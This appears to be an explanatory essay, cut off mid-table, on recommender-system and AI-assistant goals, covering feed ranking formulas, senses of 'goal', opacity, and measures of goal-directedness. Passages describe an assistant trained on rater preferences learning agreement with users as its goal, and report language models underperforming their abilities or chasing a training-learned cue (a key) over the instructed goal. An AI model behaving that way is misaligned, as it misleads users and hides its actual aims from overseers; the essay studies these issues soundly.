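# Whether people can understand or contest the hidden goals of AI systems that select their information

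## How personalised filtering works and what may be called its goal

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and suggest films on Netflix and goods on Amazon. Most use personalised filtering, which selects information for a person using data about that person and similar people. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) cites Facebook's own count of 1.9 billion daily users in June 2021. Search engines and, more recently, AI assistants also order information for people. An ordinary user cannot easily find out the purpose of the selection in any of these systems.

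Suppose a woman opens a video app and, after a recipe and a football clip, sees a video of a street accident. She does not follow the person who posted it and has never searched for anything like it. She watches to the end, feels sick, and asks why the system chose that video for her. There are several true answers, involving the clip's score, the formula behind the score, the company's income, and the habits of people who resemble her. Distinguishing them requires knowing roughly what happened in the second before the clip appeared.

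### From the pool of posts to the screen

X (2026), formerly Twitter, published a step-by-step description of its "For You" feed, with code. This feed will serve as a model for the app in the example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the big platforms are far more alike than different.

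Running a heavy prediction on every post would take too long while a screen loads, so the software first does a quick search that cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates, on Narayanan's general estimate. X draws these from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from everybody else's posts. To search the second group, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, and another converts each post into a list of the same kind. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. The accident clip must have come by this route, since the woman does not follow its author. At this stage X also drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and any post that is by an author she has blocked or contains a word she has muted.

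A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's past actions to estimate how likely she is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. These include liking the post, replying to it, sharing it or lingering over it, as well as tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. X's engineers built the network so that the estimates for one post do not depend on which other posts are in the same batch.

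A second component multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

Score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

X gives positive weights to likes and shares and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the list and takes the top posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. If the accident clip came through a feed built like this, that filter either missed it or applied a rule that permits it. The app then shows the posts, records what the user does and uses that record in the next round of predictions.

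In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and the item's age. Engineers set the first two by hand, relying on hunches about, for example, how much photos should count relative to text. By contrast, X's engineers report that they have removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, and that the network learns relevance from users' behaviour. People still choose the list of actions, the weights, the filters and a few adjustments.

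### One small score

The example below uses invented numbers and weights to compare the accident clip with a gardening clip competing for the same place on the screen.

| Action | Weight | Probability, accident clip | Probability, gardening clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Share | 20 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The accident clip scores 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.42, and the gardening clip scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35. The accident clip ranks higher, although the woman is ten times as likely to like the gardening clip and ten times as likely to dismiss the accident clip. If an engineer cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 5, the accident clip falls to 0.17 and the gardening clip to 0.30, so the order reverses even though the predictions haven't changed. No term in the sum refers to distress, so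 an engineer who looked for an instruction to upset people would not find one.

The small probabilities are realistic. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The answer to "Why me?" may therefore be only that the clip had a slightly higher predicted chance of engagement than other posts, whose chances were also small. The system may even have had little evidence of her taste for accidents. Platforms also show people unfamiliar kinds of content to learn how they react, and the clip could have been one of these trials.

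### Learning from other people, and from what people do without meaning to

The classic way to predict the woman's reaction to a clip she has never seen is collaborative filtering. *Ethics of personalized information filtering*, by Koene, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, explains that a user who has agreed with certain other users in the past will probably share their interests, so the system recommends what those others liked. Content-based filtering instead recommends items that resemble what the user liked before. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend a new item that nobody has reacted to, whereas a content-based system needs only a description of the item. Most services combine the two methods.

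A contest that Netflix announced in 2006 gave collaborative filtering a more powerful form. The company released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. The leading entries used matrix factorisation. Picture a grid with a row for each user, a column for each film and ratings in a small fraction of the cells. The method looks for a short list of hidden attributes, such that each film has some amount of each attribute and each user some liking for it. To predict a missing rating it multiplies amount by liking, attribute by attribute, and sums:

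Predicted rating = (liking₁ × amount₁) + (liking₂ × amount₂) + …

If the first attribute happens to correspond to humour and the second to information, a person with likings of 0 and 2 gets a prediction of 2 for a dry lecture (amounts 0 and 1) and 0 for a slapstick short (amounts 1 and 0). Nobody has to define humour for the program, which derives the attributes from the grid alone and labels them with numbers. Matrix factorisation in this form was too slow for billions of posts, and platforms today more often use neural networks that place users and posts as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The attributes are still unlabelled, so a system could have matched the woman with the accident clip because people with similar histories stopped to watch it, even if no person or program had marked it as upsetting.

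Most of the data comes from implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference although the user never meant it as one, such as opening a product page or letting a video run. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down, is better evidence of what a person thinks but is scarce. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches because they had orders of magnitude more of them than explicit ratings. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

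The woman watched the accident to the end out of horror, but the log records a completed view, the same entry that delight would have produced. Narayanan objects that implicit signals capture quick, automatic reactions at the expense of considered ones; a user may dwell on an angry video and regret it afterwards. This seems right but incomplete, because platforms also collect some negative signals, and a tap on "not interested" would have given the system information that her viewing time could not.

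### Assistants and AI search

An AI assistant composes its answers using a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, which its developer then trains further on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. The company that offers the assistant adds written instructions, usually hidden from the user, about tone, forbidden subjects or preferred products. In AI search, the software first retrieves web pages, and the model writes a reply from them.

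An assistant selects information through what its answer includes, what it omits and how it words things. The user sees no list in which a rejected item might appear lower down. There is also no sum of weighted clicks to inspect when the assistant answers, because the ratings used in training have already changed the network itself.

### Four things called "the goal"

When the woman asks what the system was after, she may mean any of four things.

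A user who asks about a feed's goal may mean what the company wants from it, which for a free app is largely advertising revenue. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that the business model drives the decisions of the people who design a feed. On this reading, a clip appears because the company earns money when people stay and watch.

She may mean the written objective, the quantity that engineers tell the system to maximise. In her case it is the weighted sum, and the clip appeared because it scored 0.42. Engineers do not write "revenue" into the ranking because, according to Narayanan, nobody has a good way to measure how showing one user one post at one moment affects the company's long-term fortunes. Engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, replies and viewing time, serves as a proxy because it can be measured immediately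 for every post.

The learned goal is whatever the trained model itself is directed at, if anything. This goal is harder to identify for a feed. Training rewards the network for accurately predicting users' actions, and a separate sum turns those predictions into a ranking, so the network may only make predictions. It may also have come to rely on a cue that accompanied completed views in the training data, such as a scream in the first second. Whether this counts as a goal depends on what a goal is, which philosophers dispute.

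The last thing that may be called the system's goal is its observed effect, which is what the system and its users together cause, intended or not. In this example, a woman arrives at work upset. If many people react as she did, people who post videos may also learn that accidents get views.

Writers on the subject switch between these senses, sometimes within one text. Cristianini and colleagues describe a recommender as pursuing an externally set goal, perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue, which is the company's aim. They also define the "telos" of such a system as the net effect of its choices, which is the observed effect, following the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. They define it this way because they treat the platform and its users as a single agent, but a person who wants to complain needs to know whether she is objecting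 to the company's aim or to the system's effect. Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020), in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, similarly advise operators to disclose "the goals of the designer/system", without separating the designer's goals from the system's.

The four can differ, as they did when YouTube's written objective failed to serve the company's aim. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. Clicks went up without giving the company what it wanted from them, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time.

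In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", with the declared purpose of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. In 2019 its staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that divisive posts were gaining reach. Narayanan infers from leaked documents that the cause was the weight given to reshares, which counted thirty times as much as likes until Facebook cut the ratio to one and a half in 2020. No published experiment confirms this cause, but it is fairly well established that the result ran against the declared purpose.

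The closest documented case of a gap between a company's aim and a model's learned goal comes from Netflix, where users complained that the artwork for films seemed to match their race. Black subscribers, for example, saw a thumbnail of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan explains that both sides could be right, because a model can reconstruct something close to race from viewing histories without being told to. It would be a stretch to call the pattern this model learned a goal, but the case does show a trained model sorting people in a way that its owner disclaimed.

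An assistant illustrates the gap between written objective and learned goal better than a feed does. If the written objective is a high score from the model that predicts raters' preferences, and raters in the training examples mostly preferred answers that agreed with them, the assistant could learn agreement as its goal instead. Nobody can tell the difference as long as agreeing earns high scores. The difference becomes visible when a user states something false that the raters would have wanted corrected, and the assistant agrees anyway.

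In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, the algorithmic feed's observed effect seems to differ from its written objective (Nature Asia, 2026, summarising a study in *Nature*). Turning on the feed may have shifted users' political opinions to be more conservative, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower. X describes a score based on fifteen actions, none of which concerns politics. It remains unclear whether anyone intended the effect, since the system used in the experiment may have differed from the one X later described.

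Disgusting advertisements, such as those showing toenail fungus, illustrate the difference between the goal a model learns and the effect it has on people. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on this kind out of morbid curiosity, a model trained to find clicks has succeeded. The disgust of the other 999 does not affect what the model learns. Narayanan thinks it almost certain that nobody set out to disgust people; advertisers discovered what gets clicks.

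### What secrecy, complexity and lack of expertise each hide

A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how it selects information or for what purpose. In 2016 Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of opacity that earlier debate had conflated. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, calls them intentional opacity, where someone conceals the workings; illiterate opacity, where only people with technical training can follow the workings; and intrinsic opacity, which comes from a mismatch between how humans understand the world and how algorithms represent it. In simpler terms, these are secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity, which hide different senses of the goal and need different remedies.

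Companies mainly keep the written objective secret. The public knows Facebook's weights because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. The company's aim is only partly secret. Everyone knows that an advertising business wants advertising revenue, but outsiders do not learn how managers traded it off against other things in a given decision. Companies also keep secret whatever they have measured of the observed effect. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms. Koene and colleagues attribute the secrecy to commercial advantage. Narayanan doubts that openness would harm the companies much, since their engineers already discuss these systems at conferences. Those discussions cover engineering, and the details that matter to users are somewhat different.

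Even after a company publishes the written objective, people without the expertise to read it still cannot tell what it is. The woman could download X's code tonight and understand no more than before. But the score is a weighted sum, and anyone who can follow a shopping bill can follow it once someone has explained it. Narayanan argues that recommendation algorithms are simple to understand, contrary to the common picture of an impenetrable black box, and he is persuasive about the written objective.

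His claim does not apply to the learned goal, which the network's complexity hides from everyone, including the engineers. They can print every number in the network and still not know what the numbers represent, just as the Netflix contestants had attributes without names. Reading the training program helps little. Narayanan, writing again for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, about Twitter's first release of code, noted that two models trained on the same data by different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained by the same algorithm on different data. This third kind of opacity may itself need dividing. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity within such networks and asks which common property of the networks is enough to produce each.

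Complexity also hides much of the observed effect, but this complexity is in the interactions between the system and its users, not in the network. Companies test a change by giving it to a random group and comparing that group with everyone else. This works for measuring next week's viewing time. It works badly for regret that builds up over six months, because few tests run that long and many other changes happen meanwhile. It fails for harm to public life, because people in the comparison group live in the same society and suffer the same harm.

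## Whether a machine has a goal at all

The woman who saw the accident clip can learn its score and the formula behind it if the company publishes them, but she still won't know whether the feed had a goal. People who agree on every detail of the software can disagree about that because they mean different things by "goal". Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers still have no established method for reliably attributing goals to artificial agents.

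The dispute is much older than video feeds and is easier to follow with simpler examples. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than 20 degrees and off when it is warmer. An American eel migrates to the Sargasso Sea, in the Atlantic, by whatever route its situation requires.

### What might make behaviour purposeful

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, identified purpose from behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. In some machines and animals, feedback from the goal continuously corrects the behaviour.

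The thermostat has a goal in this sense, since the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the switch. So does the eel, whose final condition is being in a particular place. The feed fits less well because it never reaches a final condition. After each completed view, the software ranks the next batch in the same way. Cristianini and colleagues define a goal more broadly, as either a state to maintain, such as 20 degrees, or a quantity to maximise, such as viewing time.

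The phrase "may be interpreted" causes more trouble, because an observer can interpret a stone rolling downhill as directed to the valley floor. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that the phrase might seem too vague to be useful, but replied that recognising purpose in some behaviour is both unavoidable and useful. Their definition also seems to require that the other object exists. A man who searches his house for keys that he left on a train is surely acting with a purpose, yet there are no keys in the house for him to reach. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 criteria in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in *Purposeful Non Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

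The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of goals centres on the observer's interpretation. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and working out what it would sensibly do next. Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as being that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

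The stance adds nothing for the thermostat, because "it closes the circuit below 20 degrees" predicts everything that "it wants the room warm" predicts. It adds a great deal for the eel, since nobody could predict the journey as well from nerves and muscles. For the feed, the stance's usefulness depends on who is predicting. The woman cannot see the weights or the probabilities, so "it shows whatever will keep me watching" may be her best available forecast. An engineer who can see the weighted sum can predict the order of the clips without mentioning a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that on Dennett's account several interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A feed may then have no single goal to discover, though this hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what to expect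 from it.

Stafford Beer directed his slogan, that the purpose of a system is what it does, at the good intentions that managers and designers declare. The encyclopaedia article *The purpose of a system is what it does* traces the slogan to a 1979 book and quotes a 2001 speech in which Beer recommended it as a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". The magazine Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer will infer a system's purpose from its actions and the resulting state.

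Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does suits the eel, which can't state a purpose, and it is a useful check on a company's mission statement. But it gives the thermostat too many purposes, because a thermostat also clicks, burns gas and dries the air. According to *Anthony Stafford Beer*, a page of quotations, he reasoned in 1985 that nobody should credit a system with a purpose at which it always fails. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that everything a system does is one of its purposes. His premise is also doubtful for people, since someone who has failed to quit smoking every January for ten years has presumably been trying to quit.

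A rival tradition, which Rajcic and Søgaard associate with the philosopher Donald Davidson, holds that a goal must be a cause inside the agent. On this view, a desire and beliefs about how to satisfy it together produce the action. A thermostat largely fits this account if desires are not required. The position of its dial, a physical part, causes the switching, and turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. The eel is harder to judge because it may represent the Sargasso Sea internally, or it may follow a chain of local cues, each leading to the next, without representing its destination. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice that makes the chain of cues more plausible. The researchers found that the animals' brains encoded progress through a task at each step, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

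The weights in a feed's scoring formula resemble the thermostat's dial. Cutting the weight on replies was enough to put the gardening clip above the accident clip, so the weighted sum is an internal cause of what the user sees. The written objective is therefore a goal in the same limited sense as the thermostat's setting. It is an open question whether the neural network that supplies the probabilities also has a learned goal. On Dennett's account, the woman can attribute a goal to the feed from her sofa, but the causal account requires evidence that is on the company's servers, where she can't examine it.

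### The feed and its users as one agent

Cristianini and colleagues follow the behavioural tradition to a conclusion that sounds odd at first, namely that the agent behind a video feed includes the people who watch it. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent is any system that can choose among several actions, where something in its environment depends on the choice.
2. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine the choice, in a way that depends on its present and earlier dealings with the environment.
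3. An autonomous agent is goal-driven if an observer can model its choices as based on expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes that each action may bring. Its choices need not be the best ones, but on average they must achieve some outcome better than random choices would.
4. A machine can have people among its parts.
5. A recommender system and its users together form a machine that satisfies the definitions in steps 1 to 3.

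Even a simple device can meet the definitions. Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo made an earlier version of the argument in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*. They give the thermostat as an example of a simple autonomous agent, and an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions as an example of an agent without autonomy. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with dignity or free will. An agent can also be autonomous without setting its own goal. Eels did not choose the Sargasso Sea as their destination, but each one picks its actions according to where it is.

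The assembly line also illustrates step 4. Workers and tools each perform a fixed operation, any competent worker can replace another, and nobody on the line needs to know what the finished product is. A bureaucracy has the same structure, with forms in place of the conveyor belt. Cristianini and colleagues call such arrangements social machines, a term from Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti, and the people in them participants. Participants interact through a standard interface that limits what they can do.

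Cristianini and colleagues support step 5 by describing what determines a recommendation. The same software with different users would recommend different videos, because it learns from their choices. But no single user controls the result, since each contributes a few clicks among billions. The designers chose a target, but they don't tell the system which video to show to whom. Cristianini and colleagues contrast this with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where the instructions come from outside, from customers who specify small tasks, such as tagging photographs, and pay people to do them. In a recommender system, they argue, the intelligence lies in the interaction of all the parts, as it does in an ant colony, and nobody inside is in charge.

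Drawing the boundary this way makes it unclear what the agent acts on. Under step 1, an agent acts on an environment, but if the users are part of the agent, so is their viewing time. One could reply that the woman with the accident clip is the environment while the system selects her clip, and that everyone else's recorded behaviour is part of the machine. One could instead treat the software alone as the agent and all users as its environment. The software would then satisfy the definitions just as well as the larger system does, so including the users is justified only if the whole has a goal that the software lacks.

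Cristianini and colleagues use the ESP game to show that a system can have a goal its participants do not share. An online platform pairs players at random and shows both the same image. They cannot communicate, and each scores by guessing the word the other will use for the image. If the picture shows a dog on a beach, "dog" is a better guess than the name of one's own dog. The best strategy is always to give the most probable description, so players who are only trying to win produce accurate labels. They need not know that they are labelling anything. Cristianini and colleagues say that 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images in a month this way. eBay's auctions work similarly. Each bidder wants to pay as little as possible and to hide his maximum price, while the auction as a whole finds the person willing to pay most.

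Cristianini and colleagues conclude from such cases that the goals of social machines may belong to neither the designers nor the participants. In their view, the goals emerge from the system as a whole and may drift as it draws in different people. The examples support the claim about participants, but not the one about designers. Labelling images was the designers' goal, though not the players', and the rules of the game served it. The same is true of eBay, and the field of mechanism design exists to find rules that make selfish participants serve a chosen end. They also describe the recommender system as having an externally set goal. They point to echo chambers, price inflation and bubbles of popularity as effects that nobody chose, and ask who is responsible for them, but it is unclear whether these effects are goals at all.

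### Side effects and purposes

Cristianini and colleagues define the purpose of an agent as the net effect of its choices. One objection is that this turns every side effect into a purpose. A thermostat's choices have the net effect of burning gas, so burning gas would count as its purpose. Requiring a better result than chance doesn't help much. If a feed upsets people more often than a random selection of clips would, upsetting them would still count as one of its goals.

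The idea of feedback in the 1943 paper suggests a way to tell a goal from a side effect. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. If the owner insulates the walls and gas consumption halves, the thermostat does nothing to bring it back up. It corrects for disturbances to the temperature but not to gas consumption, which is a good reason to call the temperature a goal and the gas consumption a side effect.

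The same test applies to a feed. If users tire of accident clips and start skipping them, the predicted engagement for those clips falls, other clips replace them and viewing time recovers. If users keep watching but accidents no longer upset them, nothing in the scoring formula will make the feed switch to more upsetting clips. So engagement, but not distress, qualifies as a goal, at least in the software.

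The result may be different for the software and its users together. If the platform demoted clips of accidents, uploaders might see their view counts drop and switch to filming street fights. The amount of shocking material would then recover, even though no engineer was aiming for shock and the formula had no weight for it. That would be evidence of the kind of goal Cristianini and colleagues have in mind, one that belongs to the whole system and to nobody in particular. So the objection does not refute them, but it puts the burden of proof on them, and they report no test of this kind. Showing that Facebook's 2018 ranking had made division a goal and not merely an effect would require evidence that divisive posts regained their reach by another route after the company cut the weight on reshares.

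### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They define a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

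To calculate MEG one needs a model of how something with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect choices would be unfair to a clumsy mouse that still mostly heads for the cheese. So for each level of success that the system could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of choosing that reaches exactly this level. Entropy is the technical measure of randomness, hence the name. Picking the most random option avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, the resulting model gives option d the probability

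P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β expresses how consistently the model favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses blindly, and as β grows it settles on the best option every time. A negative β favours worse options.

The measure then takes the model that best predicts what the system actually does and compares it with blind guessing:

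MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln P(choice) − ln (1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of options at a decision, the sum runs over the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over all the models. The result is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which gives 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

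Suppose a feed repeatedly chooses between two clips, and the chance of engagement is always 5% for one and 3% for the other. The feed picks the more engaging clip 90% of the time. If the candidate goal is engagement, the best model must also pick that clip 90% of the time, which requires β × 0.02 = ln 9, so β is about 110. The average log probability of the feed's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325 under this model and ln 0.5 = −0.693 under a coin flip, a difference of about 0.37 nats.

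| How often the feed picks the more engaging clip | MEG with respect to engagement, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The score measures how strongly the feed's choices support the engagement model over a coin flip. If the feed picks the more engaging clip in nine out of ten choices, the engagement model gives that record about forty times the probability that a coin flip does. The score is 0.37 only if the gap in engagement between the clips is constant. If the gap were one percentage point half the time and three points the other half, and the feed still chose correctly 90% of the time at each gap, the score would fall to about 0.31, because a feed directed at engagement should make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

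The feed in the last row of the table picks the duller clip nine times out of ten. It gets the same score as a feed that picks the livelier clip equally often, because both feeds' choices are equally predictable from engagement. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving negative scores to systems that do worse than random. They also prove that MEG is zero whenever the system's choices cannot affect the outcome. Changing the units of utility, for example to engagements per thousand showings, shrinks β but doesn't affect the score.

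Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence a user's preferences but doesn't know in which direction. One can then search a whole family of utility functions and take the highest score. They tried this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind pushes it about. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the official goal dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming at it. The score from the wider search hardly changed, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better. By the same reasoning, if nearly every clip in the pool is highly engaging, a feed full of engaging clips is weak evidence that the recommender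 is aiming for engagement.

Another theorem is that if a feed's choices affect revenue only through viewing time, its MEG with respect to viewing time is at least as high as its MEG with respect to revenue. A high score for viewing time therefore isn't enough to tell whether viewing time is the feed's end or a means to revenue, and other methods are needed to find out.

MEG has several limits when applied to feeds. Calculating it requires running different ways of choosing in the system's environment and observing what happens, which the company can do but a researcher with only a log of what users saw cannot. The calculation may also be unmanageable for large systems, and the published experiments ran on a laptop. The score also depends on which outcomes one measures. If the outcome is the system's own output, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top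 score, which makes the score useless. If the system is directed at something nobody measured, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness. They also warn that the score describes behaviour under the conditions of measurement and may change when those conditions do.

### Missing cheese and competing mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective, mostly using examples about mice. In one example, a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for obtaining cheese, so they object that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about outcomes a system cannot influence covers this case, since it gives every behaviour in the grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the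 highest possible score, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

This is correct about the formula, but it is only a minor problem if the score measures evidence, because behaviour in a grid without cheese should be poor evidence of an interest in cheese. The problem of the man looking for his keys remains. A mouse that ransacks an empty grid may well be after cheese, which can be tested by putting it in a grid that has some. Similarly, a feed's choices cannot affect the viewing time of a user who watches every clip to the end. The feed therefore scores zero with her, though the same software may score 0.37 with her neighbour. Anyone who measures a feed on one kind of user should expect that the score may differ for others.

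Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat today, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to the description of a goal always produces a new goal, and they see no general way to tell whether something is directed at the original goal or the new one. For a feed, the candidates might be viewing time, viewing time today, and viewing time on clips that carry advertisements. MEG gives these identical scores as long as they favour the same clips by proportionate amounts. An investigator has to choose the candidates without guidance from MEG.

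In a third example, two mice are after the same cheese, and each can watch the other. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that does not reason about it. With two mice, each one's best move depends on the other's, so a diagram of the influences contains a loop, which these causal models do not allow. Letting one mouse move first removes the loop, but the second mouse still has to interpret what the first one does. If the first walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to calculate such cases, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

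This example is the closest to a real feed, where uploaders study what the ranking rewards and the ranking learns from how people respond to the uploads. YouTube's lurid thumbnails came about this way. A company can still measure its feed over one week and treat the uploaders' behaviour as fixed, but the result may be wrong a month later.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents. They are open to the reply that the assumptions behind such measures are useful heuristics and the measures are one more tool, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to settings where they hold.

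The two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests, since MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. Once people agree on the candidate goal, the outcomes to measure and the environment, they will calculate the same number, and a company could not dispute it. Governments find unemployment figures useful even though they also depend on a choice, namely who counts as looking for work. The dependence on a model becomes harmful when someone reports the score without the choices behind it, as in "the feed has a goal of 0.37".

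### Ability and willingness in language models

Behaviour can also mislead because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese. It cannot move, so it behaves just like a stone that has no such craving. The same problem arises in practice when an AI assistant compares two insurance policies badly, because the user cannot tell whether it did its best.

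Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full use of its capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random stacking gives 15 cm on average, and the model has the skills to reach 18 cm but builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less skilled model that can reach only 16 cm, and builds 16 cm, scores 1.

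The hard part is finding out how well a model could have done. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a careful builder would measure several times. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from that test to simulate the tower the model would have built if its estimates had been equally good. In other tasks, the model had to split blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with distractions and actions that went wrong at random.

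In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and continued, despite writing that it should probably take multiple measurements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o carried out a given plan almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than other models when it also had to devise the plan, which lowered its goal-directedness score. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

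The models are now old, and the exact scores matter less than the method. The method's main weakness is that it assumes a small task reveals a model's full ability. If a model also performs below its ability on the small task, the estimate of its ability is too low and its score too high. The consistent ranking is some evidence that the method measures a real trait, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

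Everitt and colleagues measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, which is the more serious limitation for someone worried about hidden goals. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, which could compete with careful measuring. A low score might therefore mean that a model is weakly directed towards the given goal or strongly directed towards another.

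Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

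## What behaviour can show about which goal a machine has

When GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key to a locked door, it might have been pursuing the goal square or the key itself, because both goals led to the same moves. Arghal and colleagues had to remove the door, so that the key was no longer needed, before they could tell that keys attracted the model in their own right. Everything a feed shows poses the same problem, because the same selections could serve different goals, and the person watching can't run a comparable test to tell those goals apart.

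### Four clips and two goals

Suppose someone knows how many minutes a typical user would spend on each of four clips and how she would rate her satisfaction afterwards, from 0 to 10.

| Clip | Viewing time (minutes) | Stated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
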